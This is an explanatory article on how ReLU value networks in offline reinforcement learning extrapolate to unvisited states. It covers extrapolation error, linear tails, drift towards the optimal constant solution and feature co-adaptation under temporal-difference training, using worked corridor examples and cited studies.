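# How ReLU value networks assign value to unvisited states: linear extrapolation, feature co-adaptation and norm growth

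## What is a value network, and why does it give values to states it has never seen?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to choose actions that collect reward. At each step the agent is in some *state* (a robot's joint angles, a position in a game), takes an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and moves to the next state. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. Since an action can lead to reward long after the agent takes it, most methods estimate the future reward from each choice. A *value network* is a neural network that computes this estimate. It takes a state, or a state and an action, and outputs a single number, the reward to expect from there on. It gives a value for any input of the right format, even if nothing in its training resembled that input.

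Later reward usually counts for less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The *Q-function* of a policy π is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots \mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]$$

If we separate the first reward from the later ones, we get the Bellman equation, Q(s, a) = E[r + γQ(s′, a′)], where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. The value of a state-action pair is the expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next pair.

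As a small example, four cells, A, B, C and D, form a corridor. Entering D gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other move gives 0. Below C is a side room, E, with no reward and no exit. With γ = 0.9, the optimal values are Q(C, right) = 1, Q(B, right) = 0.9, Q(A, right) = 0.81 and Q(C, down) = 0. In *offline training*, an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try actions itself. Here the dataset is one recorded walk from A to D, which consists of three transitions, all moves to the right.

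### Learning from the next estimate

*Temporal-difference* (TD) training turns the Bellman equation into an update rule. If the values sit in a table, each recorded transition changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[\,r+\gamma Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The quantity r + γQ(s′, a′) is the *target*, the bracket is the *TD error*, written δ, and α is a small step size. Using the learner's own estimate, Q(s′, a′), in the target is called *bootstrapping*. Methods differ in how they choose a′. Q-learning takes the action with the highest estimate at s′. Actor-critic methods train a second network to propose actions with high estimates. Offline SARSA uses the action that the dataset records at s′.

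With a network in place of the table, the same rule adjusts the weights θ:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\big[\,r+\gamma Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a')-Q_\theta(s,a)\,\big]\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a)$$

The update treats the target as a constant, a convention known as the *stop-gradient*, so the gradient runs only through Q(s, a). This pulls the estimate at (s, a) towards the target but does not pull the estimate at (s′, a′) towards anything. The bar on θ marks a *target network*, a delayed copy of the weights that keeps the target from shifting at every step. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) gives the two usual ways to refresh it: copy the current weights across after a fixed number of steps, or blend in a small fraction τ of them each time, θ̄ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ̄. Either way, the copy lags behind the network and inherits its errors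 later.

### Features, norms and dot products

The value networks at issue here consist of layers. Each hidden layer, meaning each layer between input and output, multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant (the bias) to every entry, and replaces negative results with zero. That last operation, max(z, 0), is the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU. The output layer only takes a weighted sum. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *DR3*, a study of what TD training does to a network's internal representation, accordingly write the value as

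$$Q_\theta(s,a)=w\cdot\phi(s,a)$$

where φ, the *feature vector*, is the output of the last hidden layer and w holds the output weights.

Suppose a toy network has two inputs and one hidden layer of two units. Its weight matrix is the identity, its biases are zero, and w = (0.2, 0.1). The input x = (3, 4) produces the feature vector (3, 4) and the value 1. The input x′ = (6, 8) produces (6, 8) and the value 2. The *feature norm* is the length of the feature vector at a given input, so it is 5 at x and 10 at x′. The *parameter norm* is the length of the vector of all weights and biases, here √(1² + 1² + 0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.43, and does not depend on the input. The *feature dot product* is defined for a pair of inputs, and for x and x′ it is 3·6 + 4·8 = 50.

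These quantities can change separately. Doubling the hidden weights and halving w doubles both feature norms, raises the dot product to 200 and changes the parameter norm to about 2.83, but leaves both values the same. A long feature vector therefore does not imply a high value. A large dot product also does not imply that two feature vectors point the same way, because the dot product is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Two identical vectors of length 1 have a dot product of 1, while (10, 0) and (1, 9.95), which are almost at right angles, have a dot product of 10.

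### How an update at one input moves the value at another

In a table, changing one entry leaves the others alone. In a network all inputs share the weights, and the *tangent kernel* measures the consequence. It is the dot product of the network's gradients at two inputs:

$$k_\theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(x')$$

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, read it as the similarity of two inputs under the current weights: when the kernel is large, their predictions move together. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, derive the size of the movement with a first-order expansion. After one TD update at x with error δ, the value at x′ changes by roughly

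$$\Delta Q(x')\approx\alpha\,k_\theta(x',x)\,\delta$$

If the features are fixed and training adjusts only w, the kernel is exactly the feature dot product φ(x)·φ(x′). When the hidden layers learn too, their gradients add further terms. In the toy network, the output weights contribute 50 to the kernel between x and x′, the hidden weights 2.5 and the biases 0.05, for a total of 52.55. The kernel of x with itself is 26.3. With a step size of 0.001, a TD error of 1 at x raises the value at x by about 0.026 and the value at x′, which was not trained on and is twice as far from the origin, by about 0.053.

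This one-step formula requires only a small step. A stronger theory, which treats the kernel as constant throughout training, requires much more. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists infinitely wide hidden layers and weights that barely leave their starting values among that theory's assumptions. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) adds a mismatch specific to reinforcement learning, where practitioners update on small batches but the theory normally assumes gradients over the full dataset. Results that assume a constant kernel are therefore best read as approximations for real value networks.

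### Four kinds of input

If the person who recorded the walk in the corridor goes right nine times in ten, left one time in ten, and never down, the network can receive four kinds of input.

| Input | Corridor example | Does offline training fit its value? | Can an offline target use its value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen pair | (B, right) | Yes | Yes |
| Out-of-sample action | (B, left): possible for the recorder, absent from the data | No | Yes |
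| Out-of-distribution action at a seen state | (C, down): the recorder never does it | No | Yes |
| Unvisited state | (E, any action) | No | No, unless a learned model supplies the state |

Many authors treat the middle two rows as one category. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) states that it uses "out-of-sample" and "out-of-distribution" interchangeably. The *DR3* paper rightly distinguishes them, because enough data from the same source would include a missing action that the recorder might well have taken, but would never include (C, down).

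Inputs can also be classified by their position relative to the data, independently of this classification. The *convex hull* of a dataset is the set of all weighted averages of its points, x = Σαᵢxᵢ, where the weights αᵢ are nonnegative and sum to 1. The network interpolates at inputs inside the hull and extrapolates at inputs outside it. If cell A is at (0, 0), B at (1, 0), C at (2, 0) and E at (2, −1), then the point (1.5, 0) is an unvisited state inside the hull of the visited ones, and E is an unvisited state outside it.

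In *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022) trained Q-networks on a corridor task of their own. The agent moves along a line from −10 to 10 by up to 1 per step and earns more the closer it gets to the right-hand end. The datasets covered different parts of the line. Errors tended to be low for state-action pairs inside the convex hull of the data or close to its edge, even where the dataset had holes. So a state being unvisited does not by itself reliably predict a bad estimate. Part of a network's estimate at a new input is sound generalisation, which is the reason for using a network. The rest is *spurious value*, which comes from the network's shape or its training and not from reward obtainable there.

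### A false value enters a target

Suppose a table of values for the corridor starts with 5 at (C, down) and 0 everywhere else, and Q-learning runs over the three recorded transitions. The entry for (C, right) correctly goes to 1. The target for (B, right) is 0.9 times the highest estimate at C, which is the false 5. So Q(B, right) settles at 4.5 and Q(A, right) at 4.05, even though both pairs are in the dataset and their true values are 0.9 and 0.81. An agent that follows these estimates walks to C and turns down into the dead end.

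Nothing in the data contradicts the 5. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this holds generally for tables. Q-learning on a fixed batch converges to the correct values of a different environment, where every missing state-action pair ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial value in the table. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) shows the same effect in a gridworld. The goal was in the bottom-left corner, but the recorded policy mostly travelled to the bottom-right. With unrestricted Q-learning, large errors spread from rarely recorded actions into the well-covered part of the grid.

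The sign of the error matters as much as its size. If the table had started with −5 at (C, down), the maximum at C would have been 1 and the error would not have spread to other entries. A method that averages over actions would have spread it. For a policy that goes right or down with equal probability at C, the −5 makes the target for (B, right) 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5) = −1.8, while the true value is 0.45.

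In a network, updates at recorded pairs also change the value at (C, down), in proportion to the tangent kernel between the pairs. *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains this step for out-of-sample pairs. Achiam and colleagues note that, unlike a table, a network sets the value of a missing pair by generalisation, and bootstrapping then passes that value on to other pairs. Under some conditions the estimates diverge, which textbooks attribute to the "deadly triad" of function approximation, bootstrapping and learning from another policy's data.

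Fujimoto and colleagues named the problem *extrapolation error* in this work, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. The term refers to unrealistic values at unseen state-action pairs, caused by a mismatch between the dataset and the pairs that the current policy would visit. They gave three causes. First, the dataset may contain nothing near the queried pair. Second, a finite dataset may misrepresent how often each next state follows an action. Third, the training loss weights pairs by their frequency in the dataset, which may differ from their frequency under the policy. Only the first cause involves extrapolation in the geometric sense, so the term covers more than its name suggests.

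Their most telling experiment trained two agents on a simulated hopping robot. One agent collected the data, and both learned from it with the same algorithm over the same million time steps. The agent that didn't collect data did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the other's stayed stable. They also stressed that extrapolation error need not be positive. Choosing the highest estimate turns errors of either sign into a lasting overestimate. An agent that can act usually corrects the overestimate by trying the overrated action and receiving no reward, because the new transitions bring the estimate down. An offline agent can't make this correction because it can't collect new transitions.

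### Where wholly unvisited states come in

No recorded transition ends in the side room E, so offline training never uses the network's output there to compute a target. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the general point that training evaluates the Q-function only at states drawn from the data, though the actions may be unfamiliar. Unfamiliar states cause harm later, when the trained policy acts and drifts away from the recorded paths.

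That argument assumes that next states in the data also appear as starting states, which is mostly true when the data contains whole trajectories. Yue and colleagues deliberately violated this assumption by keeping only a random 1% or 10% of the transitions in standard robot-locomotion datasets. Many next states then had no fitted action, and the performance of all the popular offline methods they tested fell sharply.

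Unvisited states also matter in two other settings. The first is when an agent trained offline goes on learning online, because its targets start to include them. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) describes how inaccurate values in such regions can destroy a good initial policy. The second is planning or training through a model of the environment, which generates states that nobody recorded. Sims and colleagues studied methods that simulate only a few steps from each recorded state. States reachable only on the last simulated step supply targets but never receive an update, a problem the researchers call "bootstrapping from the void". When they replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, the methods still failed in most environments. Errors in simulated reward could not explain the inflated values either, because that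 would have required rewards of around 10⁸, and the sampled rewards stayed below 10.

The 5 in the corridor example was arbitrary, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. In a trained network, the architecture and the history of updates determine the sign and size of that number.

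## What shape does a ReLU network take outside its training data?

A ReLU unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its input. If we fix which units are on, the network only multiplies and adds, so its output is a linear function of the input x, V·x + a, with a slope vector V and a constant a. The inputs that share an on-off pattern form a *linear region*. Crossing into the next region switches at least one unit and changes the formula. A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so it has finitely many linear regions, however it is trained.

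Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this fact to show that the network's output along any ray from the origin eventually becomes a straight line. Each region is convex, so a ray can enter and leave it only once. The ray is infinitely long and the number of regions is finite, so beyond some distance the ray stays in a single region, where the output changes at a constant rate.

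The one-input network f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with training data on [0, 2], has two hidden units. Below 0 both units are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1 only the first is on and the output is 2x. Above 1 both are on and the output is x + 1. So f(2) = 3 at the edge of the data, f(10) = 11 and f(−10) = 0. To the right of the data, the output keeps the slope of 1 it has at the edge, regardless of the steeper slope between 0 and 1.

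Hein and colleagues studied classifiers, which turn one score per class into probabilities. Along a ray the scores grow at different constant rates, so the gap between the top two widens without limit and the network's confidence in one class approaches 100%. They proved this for almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical slopes in any region. A value network doesn't convert its output into probabilities, so the growth appears directly in the value. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ = 0.9, no true value can exceed 10, but the example network exceeds 10 at every x above 9.

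The argument applies only when inputs can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that image pixels lie between 0 and 1, so a ray leaves the set of possible images after a finite distance.

### What the architecture allows and what training finds

We can't tell from the number of regions where the last bend lies. Adding 3·ReLU(x − 5) to the example network changes nothing on [0, 2] but raises f(10) from 11 to 26, while subtracting the same term lowers f(10) to −4. All three networks have the same training loss. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) states more generally that, for any finite training window, infinitely many processes agree inside it to any tolerance and disagree arbitrarily outside it. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) argue that some weights that minimise the training loss give unbounded outputs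 far from the training data, even in architectures that behave well in practice, so a guarantee of bounded outputs has to take the starting weights and the training procedure into account.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) separates two claims that other writers often merge. The first, about linear regions, describes which functions the architecture can represent, and the second, a theorem about gradient descent, describes which of those functions training finds. Both imply that a ReLU network eventually becomes linear along any straight line leading away from the training data, but only the theorem can be used to work out how far out this happens.

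Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved the best-known theorem of the second kind. It concerns a two-layer ReLU network, meaning one hidden layer and an output layer, which gradient descent fits to fixed labels with squared loss. It assumes the constant-kernel theory of the previous section, or *tangent-kernel regime*, with an infinitely wide hidden layer, random starting weights at a certain scale and infinitesimally small steps. Take any direction v and a point x₀ = tv on the ray from the origin. Then, for any further step h > 0,

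$$f(x_0+hv)-f(x_0)\;\to\;\beta_v\,h\quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

where β_v is a constant that depends on the training data and the direction. The theorem also gives a rate. To bring the average slope over the step within ε of β_v, a distance t of order 1/ε is enough. Going ten times further out therefore shrinks the bound on the slope error about tenfold.

This happens because few hidden units switch on or off far along the ray. A unit with weights u and bias b receives the input t(u·v) + b, so it switches at t = −b/(u·v). Only a unit whose weights are nearly perpendicular to the ray can switch far out. If u·v and b are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the share of units that switch beyond distance t is arctan(1/t)/π, which is 25% at t = 1, 3.2% at t = 10 and 0.32% at t = 100. In the tangent-kernel regime, training barely moves these switching points and mainly changes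 how much each unit contributes.

A unit that switches at large t could still matter, because the formula multiplies the effect of the switch by a large input. Xu and colleagues show that the share of units switching between t and t + h falls like h/(t(t + h)), which is fast enough to outweigh the growing input.

Counting regions can't establish this. It shows only that a finite network eventually becomes linear, which might not happen until a thousand times the width of the data. It doesn't apply to the theorem's infinitely wide network, which doesn't have a finite number of regions.

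### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem covers only two layers, but later work on deeper networks agrees with it. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, prove linear extrapolation for fully connected networks of any depth in the tangent-kernel regime. However, their kernel has no bias terms, and every ReLU network without biases satisfies f(tx) = t·f(x) for positive t, so the result is almost automatic. Their contrasting result is more informative: networks that multiply the outputs of units together can extrapolate along curves, with a degree up to the number of multiplied factors. Ziomek and colleagues show, also for infinite width and any depth, that some finite datasets make the average prediction over random starting weights grow without bound.

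A second limit is that "far" in the theorem means far from the origin of the input coordinates. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) covers the reverse case, in which the data are very far from the origin, the test point is close to it, and the prediction follows a quadratic curve. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' result because the tangent kernel changes when all the inputs shift by the same amount. The quadratic case matters for a value network whose inputs are, say, raw positions around 1,000. Subtracting the average from each input avoids it.

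The third limit matters most for reinforcement learning because the theorem assumes fixed labels, while TD training fits targets that change as the network changes. The finite-region argument still applies because it holds for any weights, but the 1/t rate is no longer guaranteed.

### How straight trained networks are

Xu and colleagues tested the prediction on finite networks with two or four layers and 64 to 512 units per layer. They trained the networks on quadratic, cosine, square-root and absolute-value functions of one, two or eight inputs, using more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and training settings. For each trained network, they drew 5,000 random directions and recorded about 100 predictions along each, starting at the edge of the training data and ending ten data radii past it. They fitted a straight line to the predictions along each direction and computed R², the share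 of the variation that the line explains.

According to the main text, R² always exceeded 0.99. The appendix is more exact and says this happened in more than 96% of cases. A parabola over the same stretch would have an R² of about 0.96, so the 0.99 threshold separates straight predictions from parabolic ones. But a small bend just outside the data would barely lower R². The experiment is therefore better evidence that predictions are nearly straight over a long distance than that they are straight as soon as they leave the data.

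These networks could not extrapolate a quadratic, a cosine or a square root beyond the training data. They extrapolated linear functions well and, with suitable settings, could also match the sum of absolute values, which is linear along each ray. Ziomek and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a smaller test, where they trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on a sine wave, a line and a parabola, with five random starts each. The networks without normalisation continued the local trend from the edge of the training data.

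The activation function sets the shape of the tail. Rocha and colleagues fitted f(x) = x² on [−3, 3] with three kinds of unit:

| Unit | Shape of one unit far out | What the network did beyond the data |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | flat on one side, straight and rising on the other | continued at roughly the edge slope of 6, about 6x − 9 on the right |
| Sigmoid | flat on both sides | levelled off near 20 and 23, well above the edge value of 9 |
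| GELU, a smoothed ReLU | flat on one side, nearly straight on the other | grew linearly on both sides |

Replacing ReLU with a smooth relative such as GELU does not remove the linear tail, even though a single GELU unit grows on only one side. Fitting a symmetric curve normally takes some units that grow to the left and others that grow to the right, and each group dominates the output on its side. At x = 200 the GELU network returned about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000. In a wider check, 14 of 15 GELU networks diverged on both sides.

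Xu and colleagues ran similar tests with tanh, cosine and quadratic units, and found good extrapolation only when the activation resembled the target function. Tanh networks could extrapolate a tanh function if the training range was wide enough, but they could not extrapolate the other targets. A two-layer network with quadratic units could extrapolate a quadratic, but a four-layer network could not, because stacking quadratic layers produces polynomials of higher degree.

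### Which slope continues outwards

A straight tail can go up, down or stay level. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) gives an exact answer for networks with a single input and one hidden layer. It assumes that training finds a network that fits every data point exactly and, among all such networks, has the smallest sum of squared hidden-unit weights. This is the limit of *weight decay*, a common training penalty on large weights, as the strength of the penalty approaches zero.

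Hanin proves that every such network continues the straight line through the last two data points beyond the last one, and the line through the first two before the first one. Between data points, the network's shape depends on curvature. If the data bend upwards at two neighbouring points, the graph between them can be any upward-bending curve within certain limits. If the bends have opposite signs, the graph between them is a straight line. Curvature near the edge affects extrapolation because it makes the last slope differ from the earlier ones, and only the last slope continues beyond the data.

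The proof uses the fact that, for these networks, minimizing the weight penalty is equivalent to minimizing the total change in slope. A bend beyond the last training point would add to that total without improving the fit, so the optimal network has no bends there.

In the corridor of the previous section, a minimum-penalty network fitted to the optimal values of A, B and C (0.81, 0.9 and 1) has slope 0.1 to the right of C and slope 0.09 to the left of A. It predicts a value of 2 ten cells to the right of C and −0.09 ten cells to the left of A. The corridor has a single reward of 1, so every true value there lies between 0 and 1.

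Relying on the last two points also makes the tail sensitive to noise. If they are 0.1 apart and one label is off by 0.05, the outgoing slope is off by 0.5 and the prediction ten units away is off by 5. This is a worst case, since a real network seldom fits noisy targets exactly.

Hanin's theorem assumes no penalty on biases or on a separate linear term in the network, which is unusual in practice. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2023) reviews the alternatives. Penalising the biases multiplies the penalty on a bend at position x by √(1 + x²), so bends far from the origin are penalised more. Dropping the linear term adds a penalty on the sum of the two end slopes, which matters only with very few points or an extreme slope. Hanin also does not prove that gradient descent finds a minimum-penalty network. He considers this plausible with a fading weight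 penalty, and cites earlier work in which noise in the training labels favours exactly the same functions.

### When the straight continuation is correct

If the true function is linear, linear extrapolation can be exactly right. In a second theorem, Xu and colleagues consider a target g(x) = β·x and a training distribution that covers a connected set crossed by every ray from the origin, such as a cube around the origin. They show that a two-layer ReLU network in the tangent-kernel regime then converges to β·x everywhere as the number of examples grows. A companion lemma shows that 2d examples are enough for d inputs if they consist of a set of perpendicular vectors that spans the space, plus the negative of each.

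The condition about directions is necessary because a ReLU network can change its slope at the origin. ReLU(x) and x are equal on positive inputs, so data from the positive side alone can't distinguish them, but at x = −10 they differ by 10.

Xu and colleagues trained networks on linear targets with up to 32 inputs. They removed some directions from the training data, either by fixing the first input at 0.1 or by allowing only positive or only negative values for some inputs. Errors outside the training data were small when the data covered all directions and much larger when directions were missing. They connect this to spurious correlations, because a set of images that shows camels only in deserts also lacks some combinations of features.

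The corridor data have the same defect, because the second coordinate is always 0. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so the data never update the weights on the second coordinate, and they keep their random starting values. The estimate for the side room E, at (2, −1), depends partly on those values. If training includes weight decay, these weights shrink towards zero, the network ignores the second coordinate, and E receives the same value as C, which is 1, although the true value of E is 0.

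Rocha and colleagues name two conditions, and extrapolation can fail when either is missing. *Representability* requires that the architecture can express the true function. *Observability* requires that the data determine which of the expressible functions is the true one. A ReLU network can express |x| exactly, and it extrapolates |x| almost without error if the data include the corner at 0. It can also express a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if the data cover only three, it will not produce the other forty-seven.

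Value networks can fail in both ways. A ReLU network could easily represent a low value in E, but the recorded walk contains no evidence that E's value is low. Discounted values also fall by a constant factor with each step away from a reward, and a linear extrapolation can't follow that exponential curve for long.

### Images and text: predictions that drift to a constant

The results so far suggest that value estimates become extreme as inputs become less familiar. The main evidence against this as a general rule comes from Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They studied networks with high-dimensional inputs and found that predictions on unfamiliar inputs tended to approach a constant. The constant was close to the *optimal constant solution*, the single output that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input:

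$$f^*_{\text{constant}}=\arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(f,y_i)$$

Here the yᵢ are the training labels and 𝓛 is the loss. For squared error, the solution is the average label, about 0.90 for the three corridor values.

The experiments used eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews, with three loss functions and several architectures, including transformers. Test inputs that differed from the training data included corrupted photographs, sketches of familiar objects, blurred faces, skin images from patients in other countries, and reviews by other customers. Unfamiliarity was measured by the score of a small classifier trained to tell the test set from the training set. The score is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. As the score rose, predictions moved closer to the optimal constant solution, fairly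 consistently across datasets, losses and architectures.

Some of the networks predicted both a mean and a variance, and their predicted variance increased on unfamiliar inputs. This matches the optimal constant solution, which has a high variance, and rules out the explanation that outputs simply shrink towards zero.

#### Why the features shrink

Kang and colleagues explain the drift with three measurements on networks for handwritten digits and small photographs. First, as they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the weights in later layers passed on a weaker signal. Second, the layer outputs for unfamiliar inputs aligned less with the few directions to which the next layer's weights respond strongly. Each layer therefore discards part of an unfamiliar signal, and the losses accumulate with depth. Third, when they set the signal at a late layer to zero, so that only the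 biases from there on contributed, the output was close to the optimal constant solution. The same patterns appeared in a larger network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

The biases can be expected to encode an average because, with squared loss, the gradient for the output bias is the average prediction error. Training therefore adjusts the bias until the average error is zero. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) traces this to the start of training, when bias terms drive networks towards the optimal constant solution before the networks learn to use the input.

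Kang and colleagues also offer a theory for a narrower setting: two-class problems, an exponential loss, deep ReLU networks without hidden biases, and inputs whose length is at most 1. Earlier results show that gradient descent tends to produce small weights in this setting, which in deep, wide networks leads to weight matrices that respond to almost a single direction. If an unfamiliar input misses that direction in even one layer, the final output is small. The theory doesn't cover regression or TD training, so the measurements are better evidence for value networks.

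#### Exceptions

Two of their tests produced exceptions to this drift. The first used *adversarial* images, which an optimiser had altered to mislead a digit classifier. These images produced larger internal signals than ordinary ones, and predictions moved away from the constant. The second used a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph. Blurring the faces moved its estimates towards the constant, but adding random bright and dark pixels moved them away, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. In both exceptions, the unfamiliar input contained more of a pattern that the network used.

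#### A case close to a value network

In one of their experiments, a network took a photograph as input and predicted the reward for each possible action, which amounts to estimating a Q-function for a task that ends after one step. The reward was 1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the average reward for naming any particular class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. As noise made the photographs less like the training data, the predictions approached −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so the agent abstained more often.

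The policy in this experiment avoided risky actions because their average reward in the training data was low and predictions drifted toward that average. In offline data from a competent policy, most recorded actions have high values, so the same drift would give an unvisited dead end an unjustifiably high estimate. Kang and colleagues leave Q-learning to future work.

### Two ways of being far from the data

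The linear tail and the drift to a constant can occur in the same network. Consider

$$f(x_1,x_2)=1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$$

Suppose x₁ is spread evenly over [−1, 1] in the training data, x₂ is always 0 and the labels are 1 + x₁, so the average label is 1. The weights make the output depend on x₁ but not on x₂.

| Input | Relation to the data | Feature norm | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
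| (1, 0) | at the edge | 1 | 2 |
| (10, 0) | much further along the familiar direction | 10 | 11 |
| (1, 10) | familiar part kept, unfamiliar part added | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 10) | familiar part gone, unfamiliar part in its place | 0 | 1 |

The last three inputs all lie about ten units from the origin. The value at (10, 0) follows the linear tail that Xu and colleagues describe. At (0, 10) the features vanish and the value is the average label, as in the measurements of Kang and colleagues. The input (1, 10) fits neither pattern and keeps the value of the nearest data point, as side room E does when the network ignores the second coordinate. The estimate therefore depends on both the distance from the data and the direction of the displacement relative to the directions that the weights use.

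Xu and colleagues tested networks on larger inputs of the same kind, whereas Kang and colleagues rotated or blurred images. Rotating or blurring an image changes which pixels are bright, but limits on pixel values keep the input from growing indefinitely. Kang and colleagues' theory also caps the length of the input, so it excludes the limit t → ∞.

Rocha and colleagues reconcile the findings similarly, and claim divergence only for regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. They think other networks drift to a constant partly because their inputs are high-dimensional, and partly because they have normalisation layers and outputs that must form probabilities. The evidence favours high-dimensional inputs as the explanation. Kang and colleagues found the same trends in networks with and without normalisation, and their squared-error networks had unbounded outputs. Weight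 decay isn't the whole cause either, since they trained on three of the eight datasets without it.

A value network can resemble either of the two cases, depending on its input. What follows is inference, because neither group tested networks trained with TD learning.

A robot's state is typically a short list of joint angles, positions and velocities. Most of these vary in the training data and many affect the value, so training should put weight on nearly every coordinate. A state in which the robot moves faster than in any recording is therefore like (10, 0), and the estimate should keep rising or falling linearly. The same applies to actions when they are part of the input, so a policy that maximizes the estimate can end up choosing actions at the limit of the permitted range. Coordinates that never vary in the data are the exception, as in the corridor.

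Camera images are more like the inputs that Kang and colleagues used. They have thousands of bounded coordinates, and the later layers will barely respond to most of the ways an unfamiliar scene differs from the training data. The value estimate should then drift towards the average in that data. But the age estimates show how this can fail. If a network has learned that coins on the screen predict reward, a screen with more coins than any in the data lies far along a feature direction the network already uses. Its value estimate may well rise above anything in training.

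## Why can temporal-difference training make the features of consecutive states large and alike?

The slope of a value network outside its data depends on the feature vector φ, which training shapes. In offline experiments with TD training, the dot product between the features of consecutive state-action pairs, (s, a) and (s′, a′), often keeps growing. Kumar and colleagues named this *feature co-adaptation* in the 2021 *DR3* paper. When the dot product is large, an update at (s, a) also changes the value at (s′, a′) a lot, even if no transition in the dataset starts there.

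### Four ways to train on the same data

The main experiment used a uniform sample of 1% of the transitions that an agent stored while learning two Atari games with DQN, the standard deep Q-learning method for these games. Kumar and colleagues trained value networks on this data in four ways. They tracked the average value estimate and the average dot product between the features of each recorded state-action pair and those of the pair used in its target.

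| Method | Target for (s, a) | Next action a′ | Average feature dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised regression | the discounted return that followed in the recording | none | settles at a small value |
| Offline SARSA | r + γQ(s′, a′) | the recorded one | settles early and stays fairly flat |
| TD with sampled actions | r + γQ(s′, a′), averaged over a′ | drawn from the data-collecting policy | keeps rising |
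| Q-learning | r + γQ(s′, a′) | the one with the highest estimate | keeps rising |

The dot products kept growing while the networks' average value estimates stayed roughly constant, so the networks were not simply diverging. With sampled actions, the estimates did eventually become unstable and wrong, but long after the growth began.

Bootstrapping can't be the whole cause, because offline SARSA bootstraps too. Offline SARSA and TD with sampled actions both estimate the value of the data-collecting policy, and differ only in the next action a′ used in the target. Sampled actions can be out-of-sample, as with (B, left) in the corridor, but not out-of-distribution, because they come from the data-collecting policy. The usual explanation for offline failures, that targets use actions the policy would never take, therefore doesn't apply here.

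A smaller experiment removed another possible cause, errors in estimating the policy. Kumar and colleagues collected 256 transitions in each of two maze tasks, using a policy that took the best action 70% of the time and a random worse one otherwise. They gave the TD learner the exact action probabilities. For the first few updates, the feature dot products rose together under TD with sampled actions and SARSA. They then grew faster under TD, but levelled off or fell under SARSA.

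The growth also appeared on five Atari games with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which adds a penalty that lowers the values of unfamiliar actions. Plain DQN diverged on one of these games, Seaquest, but its dot products began to rise before its value estimates did.

Updating the target network less often did not reliably reduce the dot products between the features of consecutive states. In a maze task, copying the weights every 10 steps instead of every 5 lowered the dot products, but intervals of 50 steps or more raised them again, which Kumar and colleagues do not explain.

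### Longer vectors or more similar ones?

The dot product of two feature vectors can rise because the vectors get longer, even if their directions become less similar. For example, two vectors of length 5 with a cosine similarity of 0.99 have a dot product of about 25. If both grow to length 20 and their cosine similarity falls to 0.8, the dot product rises to 320.

Co-adaptation is defined by the dot product, so either long vectors or a high cosine can produce it, as Kumar and colleagues note. They plotted the cosine separately in an appendix. On Atari, it was generally close to 1, whether or not performance was poor. A cosine can't exceed 1, so most of the continued growth in the dot product there must have come from longer vectors. On two simulated robots, Ant and Walker2d, the cosine rose to nearly 1 and stayed there. On a third, Hopper, it started to fall during training while the dot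 product kept rising, which is possible only if the vectors lengthen.

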